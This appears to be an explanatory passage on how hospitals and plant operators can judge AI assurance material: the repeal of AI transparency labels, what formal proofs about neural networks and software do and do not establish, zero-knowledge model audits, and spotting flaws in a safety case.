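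The 12% in the table is a positive predictive value, so, like the mammogram's, it depends on how common the condition is among the patients. It is probably also the most tempting number for a nurse manager to rely on, because it is easy to picture. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients at the hospitals where the vendor tested the tool needed critical care. The tool caught 24 of them and raised 200 alerts, 176 of them false. In a department where only 15 in 1,000 patients need critical care, the same tool would catch 12 and raise about 179 false alarms, so only 6% of its alerts would be correct. The label would be accurate, but a manager who relied on it would expect about twice as many correct alerts per hundred as the department would get.

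A form also helps only if vendors fill it in properly. An entry such as "validated on diverse patient data" fills the field, so the reader sees no gap, but it is too vague to check.

### The evidence that nobody reads them

*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed version of HTI-5, is the fullest public statement of the case made by the agency, then called ASTP/ONC. It relies on the vendors' report that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. It adds that the agency has no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator has opened, recorded or modified an attribute, or that labels have led hospitals to remove a deficient algorithm or to test one on local data.

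When the agency issued HTI-1, it estimated that hospitals would choose more accurate tools if they had better information, and that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. It now says it has found no research showing any improvement in how hospitals evaluate AI. It concludes that it was wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the labels valuable when deciding whether to adopt or use a tool.

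This evidence is thin. The vendors had to pay for the labels, so they had an interest in reporting that nobody read them. The letter the agency cites for their view dates from April 2025, when the labels had been compulsory for less than four months. The vendors' report isn't a measurement, though it may well be true, since clinicians are busy and vendors talk to them often.

We can learn even less from the lack of public evidence that hospitals use the labels. It would count against the labels if someone had looked for use and found none, or if use normally became public. But a hospital committee that turns down a tool after reading its label has no reason to announce it, and researchers would have had to design a study, collect data and publish the results within a year of the first labels.

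Better evidence was possible, since ASTP/ONC cites usage figures in the same document for another feature of certified software, which helps clinicians merge records from elsewhere into a patient's chart. Customers of Epic, a large record vendor, had reconciled 66 million medications this way. Clinicians using Oracle's software were rejecting 2.69 million outside medications a month. These figures came from the vendors' own test results for 2024, before the labels became compulsory. The agency gives no comparable figures for the labels, so we don't know how often clinicians opened them. Future test results are unlikely to fill this gap because, according to Gayed, HTI-5 also narrows what vendors must report from real-world testing.

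The agency might have removed the labels even with good evidence that they were used, because it had other reasons, including a presidential order to revise rules that hold back American AI and vendors' complaint that the requirements discouraged innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination.

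The projected saving of $1.55 billion, which news reports often mention alongside the labels, is for all of HTI-5, so we can't use it to judge whether the labels cost more than they were worth.

### Readers away from the bedside

A large majority of the commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels, according to Nonalgorithmic. People who care about a rule are the most likely to comment on it, so the comments aren't a representative sample of hospitals' views. Some opponents argued that the agency had the wrong reader in mind, because a clinician on a night shift was never likely to study a model's training data, but a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams might do so before the tool went live. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, although its statement doesn't mention the labels.

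Still, the agency's own documents support the commenters' point about readers. ONC based its $3 billion estimate on healthcare organisations selecting better tools, which they do before any clinician sees an alert. *Decision support interventions* (2025), ONC's official text of the requirement, requires vendors to let "a limited set of identified users" activate the tools. Labels are most useful to those few people, because they can still decide not to activate a tool.

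The agency did say it had no evidence that administrators used the labels either. But its explanation for the lack of use, that clinicians have too little time and training, doesn't apply to a committee that meets to evaluate software.

Research on what clinicians want from AI suggests why they might ignore a label. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use the AI's output and act on it in their normal work, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians' needs also depended on their role and the kind of care they gave.

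The 31 attributes are much closer to what the experts emphasised. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert has to decide whether to call a doctor or repeat a blood test, and knowing the tool's funding source and training data won't help with that. The clinicians in the study also largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions. If American clinicians do the same, they will rarely open a label and will depend on someone else in the hospital to have read it.

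The study is small and concerns another country, and its participants were not discussing American labels. It included no interviews with procurement or safety committees, so it can't show whether such committees read or understand labels. It does give a reason to write two documents: a few lines telling ward staff what an alert means and when to distrust it, and the full list for the people who approve the tool.

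### Rarely opened, but perhaps still useful

A label could be rarely opened and still serve its purpose. For example, a hypothetical hospital runs 20 predictive tools and has a five-person AI committee. Each member opens every label twice a year, once before the committee approves or renews the tool and once for a later review, for a total of 200 openings. The tools raise 100,000 alerts in the same year, and no clinician opens a label in response. The vendor could truthfully report one opening for every 500 alerts, even though the whole committee had read every label.

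The count of 200 openings doesn't show whether reading the labels was useful, because that depends on how it affected the committee's decisions. If members approved all 20 tools and would have done so anyway, the reading achieved nothing. But if they learned from one label that a tool had never been tested on children, and kept it out of the children's ward, a few minutes of reading prevented a bad purchase.

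A label can also be useful after the purchase. Nonalgorithmic describes it as a record that lets a hospital compare what the vendor promised with what the tool did. Nobody needs to consult that record until something goes wrong. A vendor that must publish its results at outside hospitals also has a reason to test the tool there, whether or not customers read the results. This effect on vendors is plausible, but the agency's evidence doesn't address it.

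The defenders of labels also lack evidence. They have explained who ought to read the labels, but have not shown that these people do read them or make better decisions as a result. Nonalgorithmic, which regrets the repeal, agrees that an unread label doesn't protect anyone. Many hospitals may have no AI committee. Where there is one, its members may make the same mistakes as the doctors in Wegwarth and colleagues' experiment, who trusted survival rates, and a label full of impressive figures could make them too confident.

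So the fact that the labels were rarely opened doesn't show that they were useless, though they may have been. The agency had good grounds for saying that it couldn't show a benefit, but not for saying that hospitals found no value in the labels.

The agency was more receptive to a similar argument about privacy and security. It had proposed to drop all 13 of its criteria in that area but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that healthcare providers feared having to check for themselves whether the software had the necessary features. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features into a contract. Their concern applies at least as strongly to AI labels, because often only the vendor knows what data a model was trained on, whereas a hospital can hire someone to test its software's security.

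Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice best left to the market. A better defence is that encryption protects a hospital even if its staff never think about it, while a label's benefit mostly depends on someone reading it, which is a reason to find out whether anyone does.

### What would settle it

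The easiest evidence to collect would be access logs. If vendors recorded who opened each label, their role and the date, they could check whether committee members opened it in the weeks before a tool went live. Frequent opening would show only that people had looked at the labels, but if nobody opened them in those weeks, that would be strong evidence against the labels, provided that staff weren't reading copies elsewhere, such as a PDF attached to an email.

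To find out whether the labels affected decisions, researchers could read committee minutes on tools that a hospital refused, restricted or sent back with questions, and check whether the reason came from the label. They could also score a sample of labels for completeness, counting vague entries separately from blanks. If most labels were half empty, low use would reflect how vendors filled them in, and more people might have read better labels.

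An experiment would give the clearest answer. Researchers could give hospital committees files on several AI tools, some with a serious planted flaw, such as a tool for a children's ward that was trained only on data from adults. Half of the committees would get the vendor's usual sales material, and half would get the same material with a label. Researchers would then compare how many flawed tools each group approved and how many sound ones it refused.

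Suppose that committees without labels accept 95% of sound products and 80% of unsound ones, like the first reader in the earlier example, and that labels reduce the second figure to 60%. Out of 100 products, 20 of them unsound, a committee with labels would approve 12 unsound products instead of 16. The chance that an approved product is sound would rise from 83% to 86%, a modest improvement that a hospital might still think worth an hour of reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the researchers would need about 80 independent verdicts on unsound products from each group, which is feasible if several hospitals cooperate.

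The repeal could let researchers roughly compare the tools that hospitals adopt with and without labels. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that Epic has promised to keep supplying the documentation voluntarily, while smaller developers will have no obligation to supply it. Researchers would have to allow for other differences, since Epic's customers may have more staff to evaluate AI than hospitals that use a smaller vendor.

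Contracts will also give some evidence of whether hospitals value the labels. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. If large hospitals with strong bargaining power don't do this, they probably didn't value the labels much. The same omission by a small rural hospital would be harder to interpret, because the hospital may have wanted the information but been unable to insist on it.

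Hospitals that do nothing may lose ongoing performance monitoring as well as documentation. Many of the decision-support tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's device review, according to Nonalgorithmic, and no federal rule will require their developers to keep monitoring how well they perform. A hospital can measure the tools' performance on its own patients, but it will have to find the staff to do it.

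## What does a verification report prove, and can an outsider check it?

A hospital that reads an accuracy figure on a label has to trust the vendor's measurement or repeat it. A verification report can improve on this with a mathematical proof, which in some cases anyone can check by computer without trusting its author. Readers then mainly need to work out exactly what the author proved and whether it matters for their hospital or plant.

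### A property, a model, assumptions and a proof

Testers run a system on some inputs and look at the results. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input of a certain kind, including those that nobody will ever try. It has four parts, which the water company's chlorine controller can illustrate:

- The property is the statement to be proved, such as that the controller never exceeds its limit of 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre.
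- The model is a mathematical description of the system, such as the controller's program and the way a computer carries out its instructions.
- The assumptions are facts that the author takes for granted, such as that the flow meter reads correctly and the pump delivers the dose it receives.
- The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model and the assumptions to the property.

Some proofs are easy. If the last line of the program replaces any dose above 4 with 4, the command can't exceed 4, whatever the rest of the program does, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands. A buyer who mainly fears overdosing may get more assurance from a simple limiter with a short proof than from a long report on the network behind it.

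A proof also covers only the literal statement, so a controller that always commands zero would satisfy this property. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

### Proofs about neural networks

Without a limiter, the author has to reason about the network itself. This can work well for small controllers, because their inputs and outputs are physical quantities that an engineer can write rules about. ACAS Xu, a standard test case for verification tools, is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, and researchers have written ten properties to check them against.

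Image classifiers are harder to verify. Nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels show pneumonia, so nobody can prove that a network recognises it. Researchers usually prove the weaker claim that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. Even this can't be assumed, because a network can give very different answers to two images that look identical to a person, as Jia and Rinard (2020) explain in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

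The exact property is local robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an image *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in *x* by at most a chosen amount, ε. In an ordinary digital image, brightness runs from 0 to 255, so at ε = 2/255 each pixel can become up to two steps lighter or darker.

Nobody could test all of these images. A small X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, each with up to five allowed values, so the number of possible images has more than 35,000 digits. A verifier, which is a program that looks for such proofs, calculates with ranges instead. Here is how that works for a toy network with two pixels, which labels an image abnormal if its final score is above 0.375:

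1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixels are 0.60 and 0.40, and each may change by 0.01. The first therefore lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and the second between 0.39 and 0.41.
2. The network's first layer adds the pixels. The sum lies between 0.98 and 1.02.
3. Its second layer subtracts the first pixel from the sum. The lowest possible score seems to be 0.98 − 0.61 = 0.37, and the highest 1.02 − 0.59 = 0.43.
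4. Since 0.37 is below 0.375, the verifier can't rule out a change of label.

In fact the label can't change, because adding the first pixel and then subtracting it leaves only the second, which never falls below 0.39. The calculated range is too wide because step 3 combines a low value of the first pixel with a high value of the same pixel. The verifier can reduce this error by splitting the first pixel's range into two cases, 0.59–0.60 and 0.60–0.61. The lowest calculated score in each is 0.38, so the proof succeeds. But real networks involve thousands or millions of such steps, and each further split can double the number of cases, so verifiers often run out of time.

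### A report on an X-ray classifier

Imagine that a supplier sends a hospital a report on a classifier for chest X-rays. The classifier was 90% accurate on 1,000 test images, and the supplier verified 62% of the images against pixel changes of at most 2/255. If the report follows the usual practice of counting only correctly classified images as verified, the results break down like this:

| Result | Images |
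|---|---|
| Correct and verified | 620 |
| Correct but not verified | 280 |
| Wrong | 100 |

The 280 in the middle row are ambiguous. The verifier may have found a counterexample (a slightly altered image that gets a different answer) for some of them and run out of time on others. A good report would separate these two results.

Real figures show why. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include results for two networks trained to be robust to changes of 2/255 in small colour photographs:

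| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct and verified | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Verifier ran out of time | 6.6% | 14.3% |

We can't tell from these figures which network is more robust. The standard network looks more robust, but if all the unfinished images turned out to be robust, it would reach 72.6% and the wider network 74.6%. A hospital comparing two suppliers' verified percentages would face the same problem.

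The invented report proves that, for each of the 620 images, the classifier gives the same correct answer to every version whose pixels each differ from the original by at most two brightness steps. No amount of testing could establish this. The result would be reassuring if the hospital were worried about image tampering or faint electronic noise.

It doesn't cover a new scanner, though, which might make the whole picture ten steps brighter. Developers can train networks to withstand larger changes, but those networks are less accurate. When Ladner and colleagues' source networks had to withstand changes of 8/255, they classified only about 57% of the photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for about 35%.

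The report's 620 theorems each concern one particular image, so they also prove nothing about next week's patients. If new X-rays come from the same scanners and the same kinds of patient, we can expect the classifier to be correct and provably stable on about 62% of them, give or take three percentage points. Like any test result, that estimate may not hold for a different population, so the hospital would still need to measure performance on its own patients.

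A proof can't correct a wrong label either. If a radiologist missed a tumour when labelling a test image, and the classifier also labels the image normal, the report counts that answer as correct. The proof then guarantees that the classifier will make the same mistake if the image changes slightly.

The two headline percentages don't show that the classifier has learned anything. A program that labels every X-ray normal never changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust. If 90% of the test X-rays were normal, this program would be 90% accurate with 90% of images verified, and would score higher than the supplier's product. The hospital should ask how many abnormal X-rays the classifier caught, and how many of those are among the 620.

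### How good the tools are

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets.

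The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. One of the organisers also entered a deliberately simple tool to see what someone without specialist skills could achieve, and it settled 46%.

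The winner's 94% is its success rate on problems that researchers proposed and participants voted to include, not the share of real networks that are safe or that a tool could verify. The largest network tested had 138 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have billions.

Verifiers can give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a count that included failures to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one incorrect answer and the tool in fourth place had 94. An AI wrote most of Vibecheck, which had none, so this doesn't seem to have made it less reliable.

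The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they rely on another tool finding a valid counterexample to catch a false proof. If none does, the false proof could go unnoticed. To reduce this risk, they include some artificial problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. A hospital that receives a robustness report today will probably have to trust the verifier or pay someone to repeat the work with a different one.

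### When rounding breaks a guarantee

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. Many verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact, and Jia and Rinard showed that this can make a verifier's guarantees false.

Researchers took 32 images from each of two standard collections, all of which a verifier had declared robust. They ran the networks using five common software methods for the same arithmetic, which gave 320 combinations of image and method. For each image, they reduced the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched for a slightly altered image, still within the allowed range, for which rounding would change the network's answer. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases.

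The result depended heavily on how the computer did its arithmetic. Researchers broke 32 of 64 guarantees using one fast method on a graphics chip, and 8 using another method on the same chip. A guarantee that holds on the developer's computer might fail on the hospital's, even though the network is identical.

Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for the most fragile cases, so we shouldn't conclude that a quarter of all robustness guarantees are false. But an attacker could look for those cases too. Jia and Rinard also designed a network that fooled a second verifier, which would be a concern for any buyer who relied on a verifier to screen products from untrusted suppliers.

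Verifiers can widen their ranges to allow for rounding errors, or developers can avoid these errors by restricting a network to sufficiently coarse numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers state which software and hardware their results cover. This is still worth asking a supplier about, since Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic.

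### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

Someone verifying ordinary software can write the proof in a formal language, such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a proof checker can test every step. Most neural-network verification tools lack this advantage.

Finding a proof is hard because at each point there are countless possible next steps, and most of them don't lead to the theorem. Checking a proof is mechanical and takes no insight. The checker compares each step with a short list of permitted rules, for example that "A" and "if A then B" together give "B". It accepts the proof only if every step follows a rule and the last step is the theorem. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor, a rival company or an AI.

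Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model invents, and the model has to try again.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example. It states in one line that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and experts took months to verify it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote a complete 13-million-line proof in Lean in 11 days. No person could read all of that carefully, but a reader who understands the one-line statement and trusts Lean's checker can rely on the result.

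To check a proof, an outsider needs only the proof files, the theorem and the checker. Running the checker takes computer time and some technical help, but no knowledge of how the author found the proof. The outsider should also have the software list any unproved assumptions, because proof languages let authors add these. Some companies publish the necessary materials. Apple, for example, has released its code for two new encryption standards, along with the proofs and tools, so that outside experts can evaluate them.

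### What the seL4 proof assumes

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can do. The seL4 kernel is a well-known example of formal verification because its developers proved that its code does exactly what its specification describes. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

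The developers publish a list of what they took for granted, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, written for technical readers who don't know formal verification. If the water company ran its controller on seL4, different people would have to check different items:

| Assumption | In plain words | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chips work as the model predicts, within their operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with them | Plant staff, in part |
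| Other devices | No attached device overwrites the kernel's memory | The company that assembled the system |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of low-level code (on one type of chip) are correct | A specialist |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines that load the kernel are correct | A specialist |
| Information leaks | Secrets can escape only through routes included in the model | A specialist |

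The developers admit that the last assumption is false. An attacker might learn a secret from how long an operation takes, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees confidentiality only against leaks through the routes included in its model.

A list like this is far more useful to an outsider than a general assurance of safety. The plant's staff can't check the proof by hand, but they know whether the control cabinet overheats in August and who has the key. The seL4 developers say that anyone worried about the proof should worry about the assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems.

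Even a careful proof can still miss some failures. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer tested a verified data-compression program with many unusual inputs. The tests exposed a serious memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The theorem about the compression program didn't cover that software.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

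AI has made proofs like seL4's much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

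All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude turned these existing tests into theorems. A test might show that a library didn't crash on a billion inputs, whereas the theorem covers every input up to a size limit. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where tests feed data into 123 software libraries. Claude proved that the test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of the Linux operating system on a RISC-V chip, and they do not show that the libraries are secure in general.

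Suppose a hospital's imaging software uses one of these libraries. The hospital's IT staff would have to find out whether the software calls the library in the same way as the test did, and whether a scan could exceed 64 megabytes. They would also need to know whether they have the version that Claude proved safe, since it fixed bugs in some libraries first. The hospital's computers probably don't use RISC-V chips either. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof for a complete program on x86 chips, which are much more common, so proofs may soon be available for the hospital's chips too.

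The most important limit is that a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. A library that swapped the left and right sides of every scan would satisfy the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors, called logic bugs, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

A proof can show that software gives the right answers if someone has defined those answers precisely. Apple could prove this for its encryption code because public standards define what the code should produce. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's data-compression code meets its published standard. By contrast, no standard defines which patients a triage tool should flag.

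### Does the theorem state what the operator needs?

A proof checker can settle only one of the five questions in an assurance claim, which is whether the evidence supports the claim exactly as written in the theorem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They have an interest in saying this because their employer sells verification services, but the point follows from how proofs work.

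Operators can contribute a lot here, because many mistakes in a specification are about the plant. Suppose the water company receives this theorem: "For every flow between 50 and 400 litres per second, the controller commands between 1 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre." The lower limit rules out the controller that always commands zero. But the supervisor, without any knowledge of neural networks, might object that the flow reaches 450 after a storm, and that 1 milligram isn't enough when the river is full of organic matter.

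A good way to test a theorem is to look for the worst system that would still satisfy it. This is how we found the controller that never disinfects the water and the classifier that calls every X-ray normal. If the supplier's theorem allows a system the operator would never accept, the operator needs a stronger theorem or other evidence.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. If an author accidentally required the flow to be both below 50 and above 400, no situation would satisfy the assumptions. The theorem would then be true of any controller, and a checker would accept it. The operator can guard against this by asking the supplier to show that the readings from an ordinary day satisfy every assumption.

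The real statement will be in a formal language, so the supervisor will have to rely on an English translation, which might be wrong. The full statement can also be very long. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind Signal, a messaging service. The checker handled about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip. At 50 lines a page, those would fill more than 500 pages, and only a specialist could judge them.

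### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Most claims about medical AI rest on test results, because nobody can state the desired behaviour as a theorem. A cryptographic proof can still show the buyer that the supplier ran the test on the model the buyer will use. Suppliers often want to keep their models secret, so researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

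For example, a colour-blind woman has one red ball and one green ball, which look the same to her. Her friend wants to prove that they are different colours without revealing which is red. She hides the balls behind her back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then tells her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he would have a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

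An audit of the triage tool could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model, and the developer can't later produce a different model that matches it.
2. The auditor supplies test cases with known outcomes.
3. The developer runs the model on them and produces a proof that the committed model achieved the reported score.
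4. The auditor's software checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.
5. When the hospital uses the tool, each prediction comes with a proof that the same model produced it.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for an insurance company. Without the final step, a developer could pass the audit with one model and then use another.

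The auditor doesn't see the model's internal numbers or intermediate calculations, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains for language models. Some systems also cover training. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the developer commits to both the training data and the model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request further calculations on either.

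A verification report is simple to read, but its verdict covers only the calculation. In an example from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), an auditor checks whether a bank's credit scores came from its approved model, and the answer is either "compliant" or "non compliant". *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) uses "verifiable testing" to mean a proof that a reported figure came from the declared test data and the committed model. The proof doesn't show that the test cases had correct labels, that they resembled the hospital's patients, or that the score was good enough. Luck and colleagues also warn that if the developer knew the test cases beforehand, passing the test doesn't guarantee similar performance on new data.

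The other obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the amount of computing as prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. A triage tool that uses a dozen measurements is much smaller, so a proof may be practical. For large models, the paper proposes running the evaluation inside a protected area of a computer chip, which issues a signed record of which model ran and under what conditions. This takes much less computing, but the auditor has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

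A hospital that keeps the model on its own servers may have a simpler way to check which model it is using. An auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, and the hospital's IT staff can compare it in seconds with the fingerprint of the file they installed. If the fingerprints stop matching after an update, the hospital knows the audit covered a different version.

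## Can a non-specialist find the flaw in a safety case?

Most of the reasons for trusting an AI system can't be written as a formal proof, where a proof checker could reject a bad step automatically. A safety case presents them in ordinary language instead, and readers decide whether each step is convincing. They need little or no mathematics to follow it, so a plant engineer or a senior nurse might seem well placed to challenge it.

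### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a case into three elements. The claim states the property the case's author wants to establish. The evidence consists of facts about the system, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The main claim is usually too broad to test directly, so the author breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Most authors also give context, such as what their terms mean and which version of the system the case covers.

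Rushby points out that most steps in a safety case give good reason to believe their conclusion but don't prove it. For example, an engineer might argue that an aircraft component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument holds only if the component has no other mode of operation. A reader can test many steps by asking what a list leaves out. If a supplier shows that a dosing controller is safe during normal running, start-up and shutdown, the plant's staff might ask what happens when they drain a tank for cleaning.

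Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle at the top. Arrows lead down from it to smaller goals, and from those to circles that name the evidence. A parallelogram describes the strategy for breaking a goal down, a box with rounded ends gives context, and an oval marks an assumption. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), everyone with a stake in the case should be able to understand the argument.

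### A chlorine controller with three flaws

The table below is a short, invented safety case for the water company's AI controller, with three deliberate flaws. It is a table instead of a diagram because readers in the earlier experiments found facts more reliably in tables. A real case would cover many more hazards.

| Part | What the supplier wrote | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The controller is acceptably safe for dosing chlorine at this works | Claims 1 to 3 |
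| Context | "Acceptably safe" means that water leaves the works with 0.5 to 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The controller is version 3.2, as described in the design document | |
| Assumption | The flow meter reads correctly, and the pump delivers the dose that the controller commands | |
| Strategy | Show that the controller deals with every hazard on the hazard list | Hazard list |
| Claim 1 | It won't add too much chlorine | Proof that it never commands more than 4 milligrams per litre |
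| Claim 2 | It won't add too little chlorine | Report of a 12-month trial in which chlorine never fell below 0.5 milligrams per litre |
| Claim 3 | It will alert staff if a chlorine sensor gives false readings | Test in which the alarm caught 98% of false readings |

The hazard list leaves out chemical by-products. After a storm, the river carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, so the controller raises the dose to keep the level above 0.5 milligrams. But chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products called trihalomethanes, which regulators limit because long exposure may raise the risk of cancer. The controller could keep chlorine within its limits and still exceed the limit on trihalomethanes.

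The plant engineer is the right person to find this flaw, because staff at a river works already have to balance disinfection against by-products. A machine-learning specialist would probably miss it. But the table doesn't list by-products, and the engineer might miss them too after reading three tidy claims about chlorine levels. As a simple precaution, the engineer can write a hazard list before opening the supplier's, and then compare the two.

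The second flaw is in the trial. The supplier ran it at a works that treats groundwater, whose chemistry hardly changes from month to month, whereas a river's can change within hours. An engineer who opens the trial report will see the problem immediately, but it can't be seen from the table or from a circle in a diagram labelled "12-month trial report". The engineer can explain why the difference matters but can't predict how the controller would perform on river water. That would take a specialist's analysis or, better, a trial at the engineer's own works.

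The third flaw is circular reasoning, and it's much harder to see. The supplier tested the alarm on 10,000 old sensor readings, but nobody had recorded which were false. So the supplier counted a reading as false if it differed from the AI model's prediction by more than 20%. The alarm uses almost the same rule, going off when a reading differs from the prediction by more than 20% for two minutes. The test therefore measured little more than whether the alarm followed its own rule, and the supplier could have got 98% even if the model's predictions were poor.

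A reader can notice this only by comparing the description of the alarm in one document with the test method in another. A specialist would do so routinely, because anyone who evaluates models learns to ask where the correct answers came from. An engineer could ask the same question but probably wouldn't think to. Once someone points out the flaw, though, the engineer can help fix it. The plant has maintenance records of when staff found a faulty sensor, and the supplier could test the alarm against those.

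### What reviewers find in real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 fallacies in eight groups, including all three of these flaws. Leaving out the by-products is an omission of key evidence, the groundwater trial is an unrepresentative sample, and the alarm test relies on a circular definition, because the supplier defined "false reading" in a way that made the claim almost automatically true. The researchers wrote the list for safety professionals with no formal training in logic.

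They based it partly on three real safety cases, two about European air traffic and one about a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers read each case separately, noted every step they thought was faulty, and then compared notes.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
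| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers agreed on surprisingly few of the fallacies. In the first case, this was partly because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring faulty step after the first few times. But each reviewer also found two examples of misleading language in that case that the other had missed. In the third case, they later decided that one of the three fallacies A had marked was sound reasoning.

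The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed in just two pages of diagrams. In the second case, B found 8 fallacies, including 4 of the 10 (40%) that A found. If B also found 40% of all the fallacies in the case, there were 20 in total, and the two reviewers, who found 14 between them, missed 6. The numbers are very small, and fallacies that are obvious to one reviewer tend to be obvious to the other, so the true total could well be higher.

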